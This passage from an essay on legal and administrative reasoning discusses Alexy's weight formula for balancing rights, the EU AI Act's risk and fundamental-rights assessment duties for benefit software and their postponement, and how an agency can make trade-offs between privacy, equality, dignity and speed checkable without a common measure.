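The American judge Antonin Scalia thought courts could not answer a question like the last one. In *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, the majority weighed the burden an Ohio law placed on trade between states against Ohio's interests. Scalia wrote that this was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

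The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has given the best-known reply. He argues that judges can ask how seriously a measure interferes with one right, and how important it is to satisfy the other, from the shared standpoint of the constitution. They do not have to compare privacy itself with equality itself. In one of his examples, health warnings on cigarette packets interfere only lightly with tobacco companies' freedom, while the health risks of smoking are serious. The warnings are therefore justified, even though nobody can measure freedom and health in the same unit.

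Alexy expresses the comparison in a formula:

W = (I₁ × G₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × G₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how serious the interference with the first right is, and I₂ is how important it is to satisfy the second. G is the general importance of each right, and R is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy gives light, moderate and serious effects the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Reliable evidence counts as 1, plausible evidence as 1/2, and evidence that is not evidently false as 1/4. The first right takes priority if W is greater than 1, and the second does if W is less than 1. If W equals 1, the legislature may choose.

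The reply works against Scalia's objection in its general form. His line and rock seem impossible to compare because he doesn't say in what respect to compare them. A heavy rock is clearly better than a long chalk line for stopping a gate from blowing open. The constitution can likewise provide the respect in which to compare options, called the covering consideration, and judges can then rank the easy cases.

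The formula itself is less convincing, because its result depends on the numbers chosen for light, moderate and serious. Suppose the two rights are equally important in general. Recording the interviews would certainly be a moderate intrusion, and the gain in equal treatment would be serious, but the evidence for that gain is only plausible. The intrusion then counts as 2 × 1 = 2 and the gain as 4 × 1/2 = 2, so W is 1 and the legislature may choose. If the scale were 1, 2 and 3, the gain would count as only 1.5 and the intrusion would outweigh it. If it were 1, 3 and 9, the gain would count as 4.5 against 3, and recording would be allowed.

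Alexy wants the numbers to rise steeply because interference with a right becomes harder to justify as it becomes more serious. But 1, 3 and 9 also rise steeply, and the three labels do not determine which numbers are correct, so the choice of numbers alone may decide a close case. The formula is still useful as a checklist because it requires judges to state how serious they think each effect is and how good the evidence is.

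### Risk management under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, suppliers and public bodies must make similar judgements before a court is involved. The Act classes software that decides who may receive public benefits as "high-risk". Article 9 requires the supplier to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Someone must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act gives no method for combining a risk to privacy and a risk of discrimination into that overall judgement.

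Under Article 27, a public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. It has to describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong.

Neither duty applies to the agency yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for benefit software and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were not ready.

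The amendment kept the fundamental-rights assessment but lets agencies reuse parts of the data protection assessment they may already have to write. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that agencies could treat this as a shortcut and assess only data protection. At the housing agency, a data protection assessment would cover the recordings, but it could easily miss the harm of losing a hearing.

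The amendment also widens an exception to privacy for the sake of equality. To find out whether software discriminates by ethnicity, the agency may need to know claimants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Suppliers of high-risk systems could already, under strict conditions, use such data to look for bias. The amendment lets the agencies that use these systems do so too, but only exceptionally and "where strictly necessary". The law thus permits a trade-off between privacy and equality without assigning a number to either.

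### Why dignity resists a risk score

Orwat and colleagues give several reasons why regulators should not reduce dignity to a risk score:

- Nobody can express the severity of a violation in a unit that also measures restrictions of other rights.
- A scale suggests that a system may violate dignity to a certain degree.
- Dignity gives other rights part of their meaning, so it is misleading to score it as one separate item.

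They also argue that judging individuals by statistics about groups of other people can itself violate dignity. They cite a Finnish case in which a tribunal criticised a lender for using such statistics to assess whether an applicant could repay a loan.

These are good reasons not to publish a dignity score of 0.7, but an agency can still count events, such as fraud notices sent to people who never had a chance to answer.

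Orwat and colleagues go too far when they say that accepting a risk to some percentage of the population means denying those people equal moral worth. Following that view would leave the agency unable to serve anyone, as would a rule against ever risking a violation of dignity. The agency would deny people equal worth if it put the risk on the same group every time, but not if everyone shared a small risk that the agency worked hard to lower.

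### Does separate reporting only move the problem?

The agency could report the effects on each right separately, which would avoid a misleading total. Whoever reads the report and makes the decision would then have to weigh those effects. This can be better than using a formula, because a minister or director has to answer for the decision. But Article 27 doesn't specify how large a risk is too large, so an agency could list serious harms and go ahead anyway.

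Orwat and colleagues object mainly to who decides. Private standards bodies interpret fundamental rights when they write technical standards, and suppliers do so when they choose acceptable error rates. Under Article 9, suppliers have to address only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design or information. They inform the agency about the other risks, but claimants may bear those risks without knowing about them. A supplier may also compare the loss of a right with profit, whereas a court applying the proportionality test compares it with a public benefit.

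A separate report is also of little use if it comes too late. By the time the agency's director reads it, the supplier may already have set how readily the software flags a claim as fraud, and so decided how many honest families will face an investigation. To prevent this, the agency could require in its contract that it set such cutoffs itself, and it could publish the error rates it expects from each.

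### Does refusing a common measure hide trade-offs?

Defenders of a common measure raise a serious objection to all these methods, which is that officials trade off hearings against speed whether or not they use numbers. If officials refuse to say how much delay they would accept for a hearing, nobody can tell whether they are consistent, and a powerful official can favour one group and claim to be using judgement.

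People can solve part of this problem without a common scale. Suppose one office in an agency spends £200,000 on a check that prevents four wrongful evictions, while the agency turns down a check elsewhere that costs the same and would prevent ten. Moving the money would prevent six more wrongful evictions. An auditor can find this mistake by counting evictions and pounds, without deciding how many pounds an eviction is worth.

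An auditor can also find some inconsistencies in how the agency trades one value against another. Suppose that in March the agency adds three days to the average wait so that 1,000 more people get a hearing. In June it cuts 2,000 hearings to shorten the wait by two days. Each decision may look reasonable, but together they leave claimants waiting a day longer with 1,000 fewer hearings. That is worse under any weights that favor shorter waits and more hearings, so the auditor doesn't need to know which weights are right.

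This method doesn't catch every abuse, because an official could make a series of choices that always favour one kind of claimant without ever leaving things worse on every value. Requiring written reasons makes this harder, but officials can invent reasons afterwards. The agency can help prevent such abuse by publishing its rules before it sees the cases, letting claimants appeal to someone outside the office, and comparing how it treats different groups.

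A common measure doesn't remove arbitrary power either, because somebody has to choose the weights. In the panel's example, changing dignity's weight from 35% to 40% changed whether A or B came first. Orwat and colleagues warn that such numbers can create an "aura of objective truth" around political decisions. A claimant may find it easier to challenge an official's statement that "we put speed first" than a score of 6.4.

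But the objection is strong where an agency makes thousands of similar decisions. A published points system for ordering the waiting list, for example, would constrain a biased official more than a duty to give reasons in each case. The agency can adopt such a system as a convention, much as Aristotle allowed a stipulated currency for practical purposes, if it doesn't claim that the points measure what a family's need is really worth. It should use the points only to choose among options that already meet its constraints and minimums, and let claimants challenge the point values as well as the arithmetic.
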